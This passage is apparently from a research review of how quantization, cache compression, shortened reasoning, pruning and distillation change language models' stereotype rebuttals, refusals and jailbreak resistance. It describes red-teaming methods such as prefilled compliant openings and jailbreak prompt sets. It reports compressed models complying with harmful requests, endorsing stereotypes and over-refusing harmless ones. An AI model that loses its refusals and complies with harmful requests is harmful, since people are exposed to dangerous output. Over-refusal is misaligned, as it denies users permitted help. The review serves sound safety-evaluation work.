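*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured whether models would correct a stereotype in their own words, which multiple-choice questions can't show. It used two sets of prompts. The first asks a model to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. The second asks, in eight languages, for advice, stories and posts about social groups. The study covered Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B at a range of precisions, plus Bonsai-27B, which its maker had retrained from Qwen to work at 1 bit. Two judge models, one Claude and one Gemini, labelled every answer.

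At full precision, 85.6 percent of Qwen's article continuations and 63.4 percent of Gemma's rebutted the stereotype, meaning that they challenged it, corrected it or declined to continue. Compression to as few as 4.0 bits per weight changed these shares by at most 4.4 percentage points. The results changed sharply at 2.8 bits and below, and there were no builds between 2.8 and 4.0 bits.

| Build | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Answers that only repeat the opening | Change in endorsements (Claude) | Change in endorsements (Gemini) |
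|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 points | 26% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 points | 53% | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 points | at most 6% | +16.9 | +5.0 |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 points | at most 6% | +20.4 | +17.4 |

(Claude's labels give the change in rebuttals.)

The Qwen builds often just repeated the prompt. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often, but the size of Gemma's increase depends heavily on the judge. On a sample of 80 English answers, the human annotator counted 47 percent as rebuttals after weighting, compared with 63 percent for Gemini and 76 percent for Claude. Claude also labelled 134 repetitions of the prompt as endorsements until Ferrara added a rule against it, while Gemini mislabelled none of them. Changes measured by a single judge are therefore more trustworthy than absolute levels, and a change that appears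 with both judges, as Bonsai's does, is the most trustworthy.

On the eight-language prompts, Bonsai and the 2.22-bit Gemma build rebutted stereotypes less often, by 11.6 and 13.4 points respectively, but endorsed them only about 2 points more often. Bonsai more often did what the loaded request asked without stating the stereotype. More than half of Gemma's answers reached the length limit, which makes its result harder to interpret. The prompts can't show which language fares worst, because each language's set concerns a different nationality and no native speakers checked the non-English items or labels.

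This version is more cautious than Ferrara's magazine article of August 2026, which reported stereotypes in 24 to 27 percent of open-ended answers and said that compressed models kept passing the standard safety checks. In the newer results, refusal and multiple-choice tests flagged every build that gave fewer rebuttals in the answers where it kept writing, but they detected only small shifts in other behavior. The article also said that precision labels understate how much a build has been compressed, whereas the paper found that they overstate it, with "3-bit" builds storing 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight.

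Ferrara's results at 4 bits seem to show less change than those of Hua and colleagues. In Qwen's builds from 8 down to 4 bits, whether a response contained any endorsement changed on 9 to 13 percent of the eight-language prompts, no more than repeated sampling from the same model would produce. Hua's team always took the model's most likely answer, so sampling can't explain the changed answers they found. The two studies used different models, quantizers and questions, and nobody has yet established which of these explains the difference in results. Ferrara also notes that finding no large change at 4 bits doesn't prove the builds are equivalent.

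### What method papers did with the findings

In 2020, Paganini wrote that it was "currently uncommon" to test new pruning techniques for fairness and bias. The specialist literature has grown a lot since then. Hua and colleagues list six earlier papers on bias in quantized language models, published from 2023 on, and the 2026 papers described here add five more on quantization, pruning or both. All of these papers set out to study bias, but a changed reporting norm would show up in papers whose main purpose is to introduce a faster or smaller model.

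*Sparse Model Soups* (Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta, 2023) is one such paper. Its method retrains several copies of a pruned network separately and averages their weights. Most of the paper concerns accuracy, but the main text cites both 2020 studies and summarizes a fairness test on CelebA, with the full results in an appendix. With 97 percent of the weights removed, the new method and ordinary pruning had almost the same overall accuracy, at 97.79 and 97.74 percent. The unpruned network recognized 94.4 percent of blond men, compared with 89.4 percent for the new method and 87.4 percent for ordinary pruning. On women without blond hair, the new method did worse than ordinary pruning, at 97.7 percent against 98.9 percent.

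The 2-point advantage for blond men is about the size of the variation between runs, so it may not be real. It is also hard to compare with the 2020 results, because the unpruned model of Zimmer and colleagues missed about 6 percent of blond men, while the one in the original experiment missed 63 percent.

Even so, the paper shows that a method paper can easily include a subgroup table on a public dataset. But its authors cite earlier work in which combining several models' predictions had helped minority groups, so they had reason to hope for a good result. Subgroup results from authors who had no such reason would be stronger evidence of a norm.

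Other researchers published their compression methods and their bias studies separately. Dan Alistarh co-wrote the GPTQ paper, which called for a study of bias, and then the 2023 study of bias in pruned vision models. The concern led to a separate paper on a different kind of compression and model, while the GPTQ results included no measure of bias.

Other method papers like *Sparse Model Soups* may well exist, but the partial evidence suggests they are unusual. The conference count by Ruder and colleagues, which found so little overlap between efficiency and fairness, covered papers published a year after the first warnings. As late as August 2026, Wu and colleagues wrote that researchers often use perplexity and average accuracy to judge whether compression has preserved a model's quality.

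## Experiments on refusal after weight quantization

Leaving refusal out of a results table omits little information if a compressed model that keeps its quality also keeps its refusals. Kadadekar tested that assumption directly in June 2026, and other teams have measured refusal in quantized chat models since 2025. Their results range from a collapse in refusal to a slight improvement, partly because of real differences in refusal and partly because of how they counted refusals.

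### Nine builds that a quality check would pass

Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six models, each with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Six versions were baselines. Another 34 used the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and ranged in precision from 8 bits per weight to between 2 and 3 bits. The other 11 were 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ builds.

Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The quality measures were BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference text; ROUGE-L, which compares their wording; and a coherence score. The safety prompts covered truthfulness, bias, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

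A build counts as a "hidden danger" if it meets two conditions:

- its quality score is no more than 2 points below the baseline's
- its refusal rate is at least 10 points below the baseline's

A team that tested safety only where quality had dropped would approve such a build. Nine of the 45 builds met the rule. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), an unsigned write-up of the same 51 versions, shows that the published refusal figures come from a keyword search. It also reports a second count, by a judge model, for most of the nine builds.

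| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, by keywords | Change in refusal, by judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not given |
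| Llama 3.2 1B | llama.cpp, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

Refusal rates also fell by more than 10 points in at least four other builds, but a quality check would have caught these because their BERTScores fell by about 10 to 14 points. When refusals are counted by keyword, the quality check therefore misses more of the large drops in refusal than it catches.

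Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the builds of each model. All 36 pairings were positively correlated in some models and negatively in others. Nearly all would split this way even if quality and safety were unrelated, because all six models would then agree in sign for only about one pairing in 32. The result fits the view that quality is a poor predictor of safety, but it is weak evidence for the interpretation in Banterhearts, that the two are strongly related within each model but in opposite directions in different models.

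### Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits

The top row of the table is the most extreme. Banterhearts' figures imply that, by the keyword count, the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B refused about 94 percent of the harmful prompts and the GPTQ build about 25 percent. BERTScore rose by 8.5 points, ROUGE-L by 27.3 and coherence by 18.3, so anyone looking only at these quality scores would have thought the build was an improvement.

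The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M can also be labeled "4-bit" in a results table, although it averages 4.85 bits per weight, compared with about 4 for GPTQ. In that format, the same model's BERTScore rose by 1.9 points and its refusal rate fell by only 3.2 points.

These results don't establish that GPTQ destroys refusal and Q4_K_M preserves it, because the two builds also ran in different software. The baseline and the Q4_K_M build ran in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, while the GPTQ build ran in the Transformers library. Coarser rounding is unlikely to explain a 27-point gain in ROUGE-L. Something else may have changed between the two programs, such as how they format a prompt or end a reply, and that could also have changed refusal. Testing the uncompressed model in Transformers would have separated the effects of quantization and software. Kadadekar did load uncompressed models there to study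 their internal activations, but the refusal comparison used the Ollama baseline.

The cause matters a great deal for a claim about GPTQ, but it hardly matters to someone about to deploy that build in that software, because the refusals are gone either way.

None of the nine builds uses Q4_K_M, but the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3.2 3B is exactly at the threshold. It lost 10.00 points of refusal and 0.9 points of BERTScore. It counts under Kadadekar's wording ("at least 10 points") but not under Banterhearts' stricter wording (more than 10). The judge model scored this build as refusing every harmful prompt, so the keyword count is probably wrong.

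### When the detector changes with the build

Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9 percent, and the paper reports that no hidden build changed category. That is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the first judge's labels already show refusals falling by only 3.6 points in two of the nine hidden builds. Five of the nine meet the rule on both the keyword and judge measures. The two Mistral builds have only a keyword figure, which is nearly useless because Mistral words its refusals unusually. In the llama.cpp builds of that model, keyword matching found refusals on 12 to 29 percent of harmful prompts, while the judge found them on 83 to 93 percent.

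A detector that misses refusals isn't necessarily a problem for a comparison, provided it misses them equally often in both versions. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge work out when it becomes one. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Then

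measured refusal rate = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

If the detector's sensitivity s and specificity c are the same for the baseline and the quantized build, the measured change in refusal rate is the true change multiplied by (s + c − 1). A better-than-chance detector can therefore shrink an effect but can't create one. If quantization changes s, however, the measured rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose the baseline and the build both refuse 90 percent of prompts, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If it detects 95 percent of the baseline's refusals but only 75 percent of the build's, the measured rate drops from 85.5 to 67.5 percent.

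Kadadekar's own data suggest that s changes. In builds that lost more refusals, the remaining refusals were longer and had more varied openings. Kadadekar used these changes in a lightweight four-feature screen, which flagged all nine hidden builds and one near miss for full safety testing and marked 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk. The screen's cut-off was tuned on the same 45 builds, so its perfect score probably overstates how well it would work on new ones. Part of the score may also come from keyword errors, because a keyword list misses more refusals when their wording varies. In the 2-bit llama.cpp build of Llama 3.2 1B, the keyword list detected refusals on 36.8 percent of prompts, while the judge detected them on 97.7 percent.

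Abbas and colleagues measured the size of the problem in eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. They ran the 520 AdvBench requests through each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and two people labelled a sample of 100 replies. Their first detector searched the opening 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases and found only a third of the refusals in that sample. It missed some because one model family's replies used curly apostrophes, which the phrase list didn't contain, and others because the refusal came after a long preamble. The sample deliberately included 20 refusals missed in these ways, and the detector found 60 percent of the rest. Fixing both faults raised the detection rate to 80 percent of refusals in the whole sample.

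At 4 bits, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusal, averaged over the models. The human labels divide that fall into three parts:

- 2.6 points were replies that had become harmful
- 1.0 point was replies that neither refused nor did harm
- 1.1 points were refusals that the detector had missed

Harmful replies therefore still increase from 16 to 4 bits, but by only a little over half as much as the keyword figure suggests. This estimate assumes that replies with the same machine labels were equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. A difference of 2.6 points would cancel or double the rise, depending on its sign, and the available human labels are compatible with differences from −23 to +31 points.

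The average also combines very different results. The share of prompts that SmolLM2-1.7B failed to refuse rose by 18.5 percentage points, while the share for three of the other models changed by less than one point.

### Rounding compared with other disturbances of the same size

Kaya (November 2026) asked why quantization would affect refusal. Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes every weight slightly. Refusal might be so fragile that any change of that size would shift it, in a direction that depends on the model. Or the effect might depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

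The experiments used three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, in two settings. In the forced-start setting, the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued it. In the free-start setting, the model received jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. Kaya first explored the free-start setting on 200 prompts, then tested the findings on 400 others.

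| Model | Change in compliance at 4 bits, forced start | Change in compliance at 4 bits, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two changes, +6.2 and −10.3 percentage points, are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The decrease was in Llama, which complied with 45.0 percent of the held-out jailbreaks at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. On 54 of the 400 prompts only the original model complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit version did.

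That figure alone could mislead readers into thinking that quantization had made Llama safer, because the build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2 percent against 9.5). Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. This exploratory check suggests that the build had become more sensitive to the jailbreak style but no better at recognizing harm.

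To separate the pattern of the error from its size, Kaya took the rounding error E, which is the difference between the rounded and the original weights, and built models with the weights

W + a × E

The factor a multiplies the rounding error in each weight. Setting a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit version, a = −1 reverses the sign of each error, and a = ½ or 2 halves or doubles it. Six further controls made random changes of the same size to the weights, three by shuffling the rounding errors and three by replacing them with random noise.

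| Disturbance | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random controls | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Compliance changes almost in proportion to the rounding error, and the change reverses direction when the error is reversed. Random disturbances have an average effect near zero. Neither result with a reversed error is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the result for the corresponding real build. Kaya concludes that each shift in compliance depends on the specific rounding error.

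The evidence is less clear for Llama because its three shuffled controls averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and individual random controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

The most relevant result on quality comes from the half-error build of Llama. It already complied 5.8 points less often, although its perplexity on the original model's harmless replies had risen by only about half a percent, which a compression paper would report as no loss. Conversely, one 4-bit format raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity on such replies by about 30 percent without changing its forced-start behavior, while the default format raised perplexity by half as much and did change that behavior.

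### Why one changed answer proves nothing

Kaya used 8-bit builds as a control, and their churn was 3 to 10 percent. Random sampling didn't cause this churn, because the models always took the most likely next token and rerunning the same weights gave identical text. But where two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges. Only 7 to 35 percent of the 8-bit replies matched the original model's word for word.

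At 4 bits, roughly twice as many labels changed. For Llama with a forced start, 104 of 562 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the net change was zero. Two sampled runs of the uncompressed Llama differed on about as many prompts. A paper therefore shows very little by printing a harmful request that the original model refused and the quantized model answered. Researchers could probably find a similar example in an 8-bit model, or by running the original twice with sampling on.

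However, 8-bit quantization isn't a reliable control for every model and method. When Abbas and colleagues used the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 percentage points more often than at 16 bits. Its 8-bit answers also depended on which other prompts the software processed in the same batch. Shuffling the 520 prompts changed the refusal label on 35 of them at 8 bits, compared with 1 at 16 bits, although the total number of refusals barely changed.

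Labelling is a further source of error. For the forced-start test, Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build had written which. Scaled up to all the prompts, these labels give a shift of +19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (95 percent interval 6 to 33), three times the judge model's figure. Much of the gap seems to come from the limit of 128 tokens per reply. Many replies opened like a refusal, began to comply and then were cut off. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge model counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. Both sets of labels show that the build got worse, but how much worse is very uncertain.

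### Larger models and milder results

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They started from an existing set of safety questions, kept those that GPT-4o rated as likely to draw a refusal, and removed unclear ones by hand, leaving 1,067 questions. A judge model then marked each answer as safe or not.

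| Build | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | Mistral 7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model less safe, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM build gave more safe answers than its 4-bit QuIP# build. The results also depended on the questions used. Llama's AWQ build lost 3.6 points on the harder set but 0.6 on the original, easier one.

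Five linguists also rated answers from four versions of Llama, and the judge model's ratings matched theirs 92 percent of the time. Their categories separate unsafe answers from other failures, which a safe-or-unsafe score does not. In a 2-bit QuIP# build, safe answers fell from 90.6 to 78.8 percent. About half of that drop came from a rise in unsafe answers, from 7.4 to 13.5 percent. Nearly all the rest was gibberish and repetition, which a quality check should detect.

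Prasad and Pal (2026) report the most reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and used six judge models to assess about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

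### Where the disagreements come from

| Study | Models | 4-bit builds | Labels | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6 | GPTQ, AWQ, Q4_K_M | keywords, judge models | refusal fell by 12 to 68 points in at least 9 of 11 GPTQ and AWQ builds |
| Kaya | 3 | several, including AWQ and Q4_K_M | judge models, one person | one model complied more, one less |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 2 | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# | judge model, five people | safe answers changed by +0.2 to −8.6 points |
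| Prasad and Pal | 9 | AWQ | six judge models | attack success level or lower in 7 of 9 |
| Abbas and colleagues | 8 | NF4 | keywords, classifiers, two people | refusal fell by 3.6 points on average |

Differences between models explain part of this. Prasad and Pal found the damage concentrated in their weakest model, and Abbas and colleagues found large losses in some small models and none in others. But model differences can't explain all of it, because Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B and got different results. Kadadekar's AWQ build refused 22.7 points less often than the original, whether refusals were scored by keywords or by the judge. Kaya's AWQ build complied with jailbreaks only 1.0 point more often, which was not statistically significant. With GPTQ, the two studies found effects in opposite directions, with Kaya's build complying 5.2 points less often than the original.

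Builds that share a method name can evidently differ. Kadadekar made these builds with the programs AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, and Kaya used mlx-lm, a tool for Apple computers. Their prompts also differed, as did their baselines, because Kaya compared each build with an original in the same software. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

The mismatched baseline may well have caused the most extreme falls, though no experiment has confirmed this. The two studies do agree on Q4_K_M, which produced no significant shift in either model that Kaya tested with it and a change of at most 2.7 points as measured by Kadadekar's judge.

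The way a model is prompted can determine the result, even for a single quantized version. Quantization to 4 bits changed how Kaya's Llama model responded to jailbreak prompts when the model wrote its reply from the start. The change disappeared when the software began the reply to the same prompts with a short compliant opening.

Decoding, the procedure that picks each next token, can also affect refusal. Its main setting is temperature. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, and at higher values it chooses more randomly. Prasad and Pal varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found that their measure of unstable decisions reached 53 percent in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature mostly didn't amplify each other's effects.

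A model can switch between refusing and complying even without compression. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with four temperatures and five random seeds, and 18 to 28 percent of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. A lower temperature isn't always safer. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which a Llama 2 chat model refused a prompt at a temperature of 0.9 but not at 0.7.

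### What one safety score can settle

Reporting a quantized model's refusal rate beside the baseline's would expose a large regression. Under GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell 68 points by one count and 44 by the other, a drop large enough to show up with any plausible judge or choice of seed. Quality scores did not reveal the drop, so they can't replace a refusal test.

A quantized model's safety score must be compared with the original model's score to show what quantization changed. On Kharinaev and colleagues' questions, uncompressed Mistral gave 84.8 percent safe answers and the QuIP# build of Llama gave 84.4, but Llama's score was 8.6 points higher before quantization.

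Small differences are much harder to interpret. With 562 prompts and churn of 18 percent, chance alone would produce a net change of up to about 3.5 points in either direction 95 percent of the time. A single test on a few hundred prompts is therefore not enough to show that a 2-point drop is a real regression, or to rule out a 3-point regression when no drop appears.

An average over several models can also hide changes that matter to users. Abbas and colleagues found that over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose only from 18.6 to 19.1 percent on average when eight models were quantized to 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

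Some tests with "safety" in their name don't measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It answered 63.3 percent of open-ended questions safely, compared with 93.1 percent for the original model. But both versions scored 73.9 percent on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

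## Experiments on cache compression, shorter reasoning, pruning and distillation

Anyone writing a reporting rule has to decide which papers it covers, and many efficiency papers propose methods other than weight quantization. Researchers have tested most of these methods for safety at least once. The results are mixed, and several apparent safety improvements only reflect a loss of ability.

### Rounding the key-value cache

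The key-value cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. To write the next token, the model compares a new list of numbers with all the stored keys and uses the matches to set how much each stored value counts. Cache quantization rounds the keys and values but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The rounding errors still change how strongly the model attends to each earlier token.

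The damage from quantization depends on which numbers share a scale. At 4 bits, 15 equal steps cover the distance from the smallest number to the largest. Suppose one position in the key (a "channel") ranges from 0 to 30 and another from 0 to 0.9. If both use the same scale, each step is 30 / 15 = 2, and everything in the second channel rounds to 0. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* argues that in many models refusal depends on a few such low-range channels. Perplexity reflects all the channels together, so it may barely change when these few are lost.

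The paper tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on the 520 AdvBench requests. Its main measure is the conditional flip rate, the share of the baseline's refusals that turn into compliance. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B behaved very differently:

| Cache precision | Gemma perplexity | Gemma refusal rate | Gemma conditional flips | Mistral perplexity | Mistral refusal rate | Mistral conditional flips |
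|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.73 | 99.0% | – | 5.22 | 63.1% | – |
| 8-bit | 7.74 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 5.22 | 63.3% | 2.7% |
| 4-bit | 7.85 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 5.37 | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| 3-bit | 11.72 | 98.3% | 0.8% | 7.04 | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| 2-bit | 2,589 | 8.1% | 91.8% | 138 | 17.7% | 80.2% |

At 3 bits, Mistral refuses almost the same number of requests as at 16 bits, but not the same ones. It stopped refusing 56 requests, or 17.1 percent of those it had refused at 16 bits, and started refusing 58 others, so 22 percent of its 520 responses changed. At 4 bits, it stopped refusing 50 requests and started refusing 44 others, a net loss of 6 refusals. The paper presents the 4-bit result as a silent collapse, because 15.2 percent of the original refusals disappeared while perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The counts are good evidence that Mistral's refusals became unstable, but weak evidence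 that they became rarer.

Other models did refuse fewer requests on balance. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B went from refusing 99 percent of the requests to 10 percent, but its perplexity also rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so a routine check would have caught the problem. Yi-1.5-9B is more worrying because its refusal rate fell from 91.9 to 74.6 percent at 3 bits while its perplexity rose by only about a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, yet its refusal rate increased slightly, from 93.1 to 96.3 percent. Its refusals of harmless prompts also increased, from 7.6 to 30.4 percent. At 2 bits, the refusal rates of all eleven models fell by at least 45 percentage points.

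Bit width alone isn't enough to predict how a cache method will affect refusals. When the researchers gave each group of 64 channels its own scale, Gemma's conditional flip rate at 2 bits fell from 91.8 to 2.7 percent, using about 3 percent more cache memory. The number format matters even at 8 bits. In the serving program vLLM, one 8-bit floating-point format flipped 30.3 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals and another flipped 7.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the paper's 8-bit simulation.

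### Shorter reasoning

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the original versions of models with versions made to reason more briefly, across six base models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The researchers sent each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a judge model to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. They also measured how often each model completed harmful multi-step tasks with tools, how well it did on a quiz in 29 languages, and whether it indicated when the provided text did not answer a question.

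Qwen3-8B was tested with the widest range of methods. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a specified length, and has an "exact" and a "maximum" version. TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning. The simplest method adds "Be concise." to the instructions. The last row shows the team's own method, which trains on pairs of replies where the better one is also shorter.

| Qwen3-8B version | Reasoning tokens on HarmBench | Safe replies | Harmful tool tasks completed | Multilingual accuracy |
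|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| L1, exact | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| L1, maximum | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| "Be concise." | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Preference training | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% |

Both L1 versions lost 10 points or more of safety and got better at the multilingual quiz, so a results table limited to accuracy would show an improvement. With only 400 prompts, the smaller losses are less certain. (The request to be concise made the reasoning on harmful prompts longer, which suggests that authors should also check the saving on the safety test itself.)

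Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't have to reduce safety. On another 8-billion-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the original gave safe replies 71.5 percent of the time and the preference-trained version 82.2 percent. Five versions made by merging the weights of several models ranged from 62.0 to 75.2 percent, depending on the merging recipe.

Zeng and colleagues also combine safety and length in one efficiency score. If S is the shortened model's safety score, L its average reasoning length, and S₀ and L₀ the same figures for the original, then

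E = (S / S₀)² × √(L₀ / L)

A score above 1 counts as a net benefit. For a shortened version of QwQ-32B-Preview, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 54.2 percent while the reasoning shrank from 1,718 to 847 tokens:

E = (54.2 / 64.2)² × √(1718 / 847) ≈ 0.71 × 1.42 ≈ 1.02

A model that lost 10 points of safety therefore counts as a small improvement. Zeng and colleagues say its profile may be favorable, but note that it is a single observation. The result follows from the formula, in which halving the length multiplies E by 1.41, so a model can lose 16 percent of its safety score before E drops below 1. Zeng and colleagues also report the raw scores, and they calculate E separately for each kind of test because an average across tests would hide even more.

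### Unwilling or unable

*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study applied quantization, pruning and cache compression to three reasoning models and attacked them with two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply on a six-point scale. Many of the compressed models scored as safer, especially those using SnapKV, which keeps only the cache entries that seem most useful.

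| Model | Harmfulness, full cache | Harmfulness, SnapKV | AIME score, full cache | AIME score, SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.92 | 0.78 | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.18 | 1.10 | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.46 | 2.36 | 66.7% | 36.7% |

(Harmfulness is for the first prompt set. AIME is a mathematics competition.)

The models had also become much worse at mathematics. When the team sorted the harmless replies, it found that under cache compression, refusals had become rarer and failed attempts to comply more common. These attempts became incoherent before producing anything usable.

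An attack success rate depends on both how often a model attempts harmful requests and how often those attempts succeed. Suppose a baseline attempts 50 of 100 harmful requests and succeeds at 80 percent of them, which gives 40 harmful replies. If a compressed version attempts 70 and succeeds at 40 percent, it gives 28. The compressed version looks safer by attack success rate, although it refuses 20 fewer requests. If an engineer then repaired its reasoning without restoring the refusals, its success rate would return to 80 percent and it would give 56 harmful replies. Papers should therefore report safety results alongside capability results from the same build, and label refusals separately from failed attempts.

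Read this way, the two studies are compatible. The L1 versions of Qwen3-8B kept their ability, so their loss of safety was visible, while the SnapKV models lost so much ability that they looked safer. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem and left most of their smaller models out of the tool-use test, because those models lacked the skill to complete harmful tasks.

Harm and ability are less closely linked than Yang, Cao and colleagues suggest. The GPTQ build of R1-Distill-Llama-8B became more harmful on the first prompt set (3.54 against 2.92) even as its AIME score fell from 46.7 to 26.7 percent. On the second set, the same build became less harmful. With 50 prompts in each set, a few replies can shift an average noticeably. The researchers also argue that failed attempts are peculiar to reasoning models, but their control experiment only partly supports this. SnapKV raised the failure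 rate from 10.5 to 26.4 percent in an ordinary Llama chat model and from 8.2 to 21.0 percent in a Qwen chat model.

### Pruning and distillation on common measures

Pruning and distillation change a model more drastically than rounding does, and *UniComp* runs the same tests on all three. Von Rad and colleagues report each result as a percentage of the original model's score, so 100 means no loss. Wanda and SparseGPT removed half of the weights. AWQ and GPTQ rounded to 4 bits, and SmoothQuant to 8. The distilled models are Minitron-Width, a narrowed Llama trained on the original's outputs, and Low-Rank Clone, which was distilled from Qwen.

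| Method | Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | Safety, Qwen-2.5-7B | Fairness, Llama | Fairness, Qwen | Truthfulness, Llama | Truthfulness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 100.7 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 58.2 | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| SparseGPT | 100.9 | 78.3 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 96.6 |
| AWQ | 98.0 | 93.1 | 67.5 | 102.6 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| GPTQ | 84.4 | 86.8 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| SmoothQuant | 101.9 | 96.3 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
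| Distillation | 84.2 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 124.1 | 54.3 | 96.2 |

No method is safest on every measure. Pruning left Llama's safety score intact but lowered Qwen's by nearly a quarter. The distilled models did poorly on safety in both families, and a third student, made by removing half of Llama's layers, kept 86.4 percent of its safety score. The sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that a student learns by imitating its teacher on a set of texts, and will pick up few refusals if those texts contain few harmful requests.

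Across all 17 combinations of method and model, retained performance and retained safety were essentially uncorrelated (−0.04). With 17 points, only a fairly strong correlation could be distinguished from chance. The safety score also averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal, so a model that refused less of everything would score lower on the first two and higher on the third.

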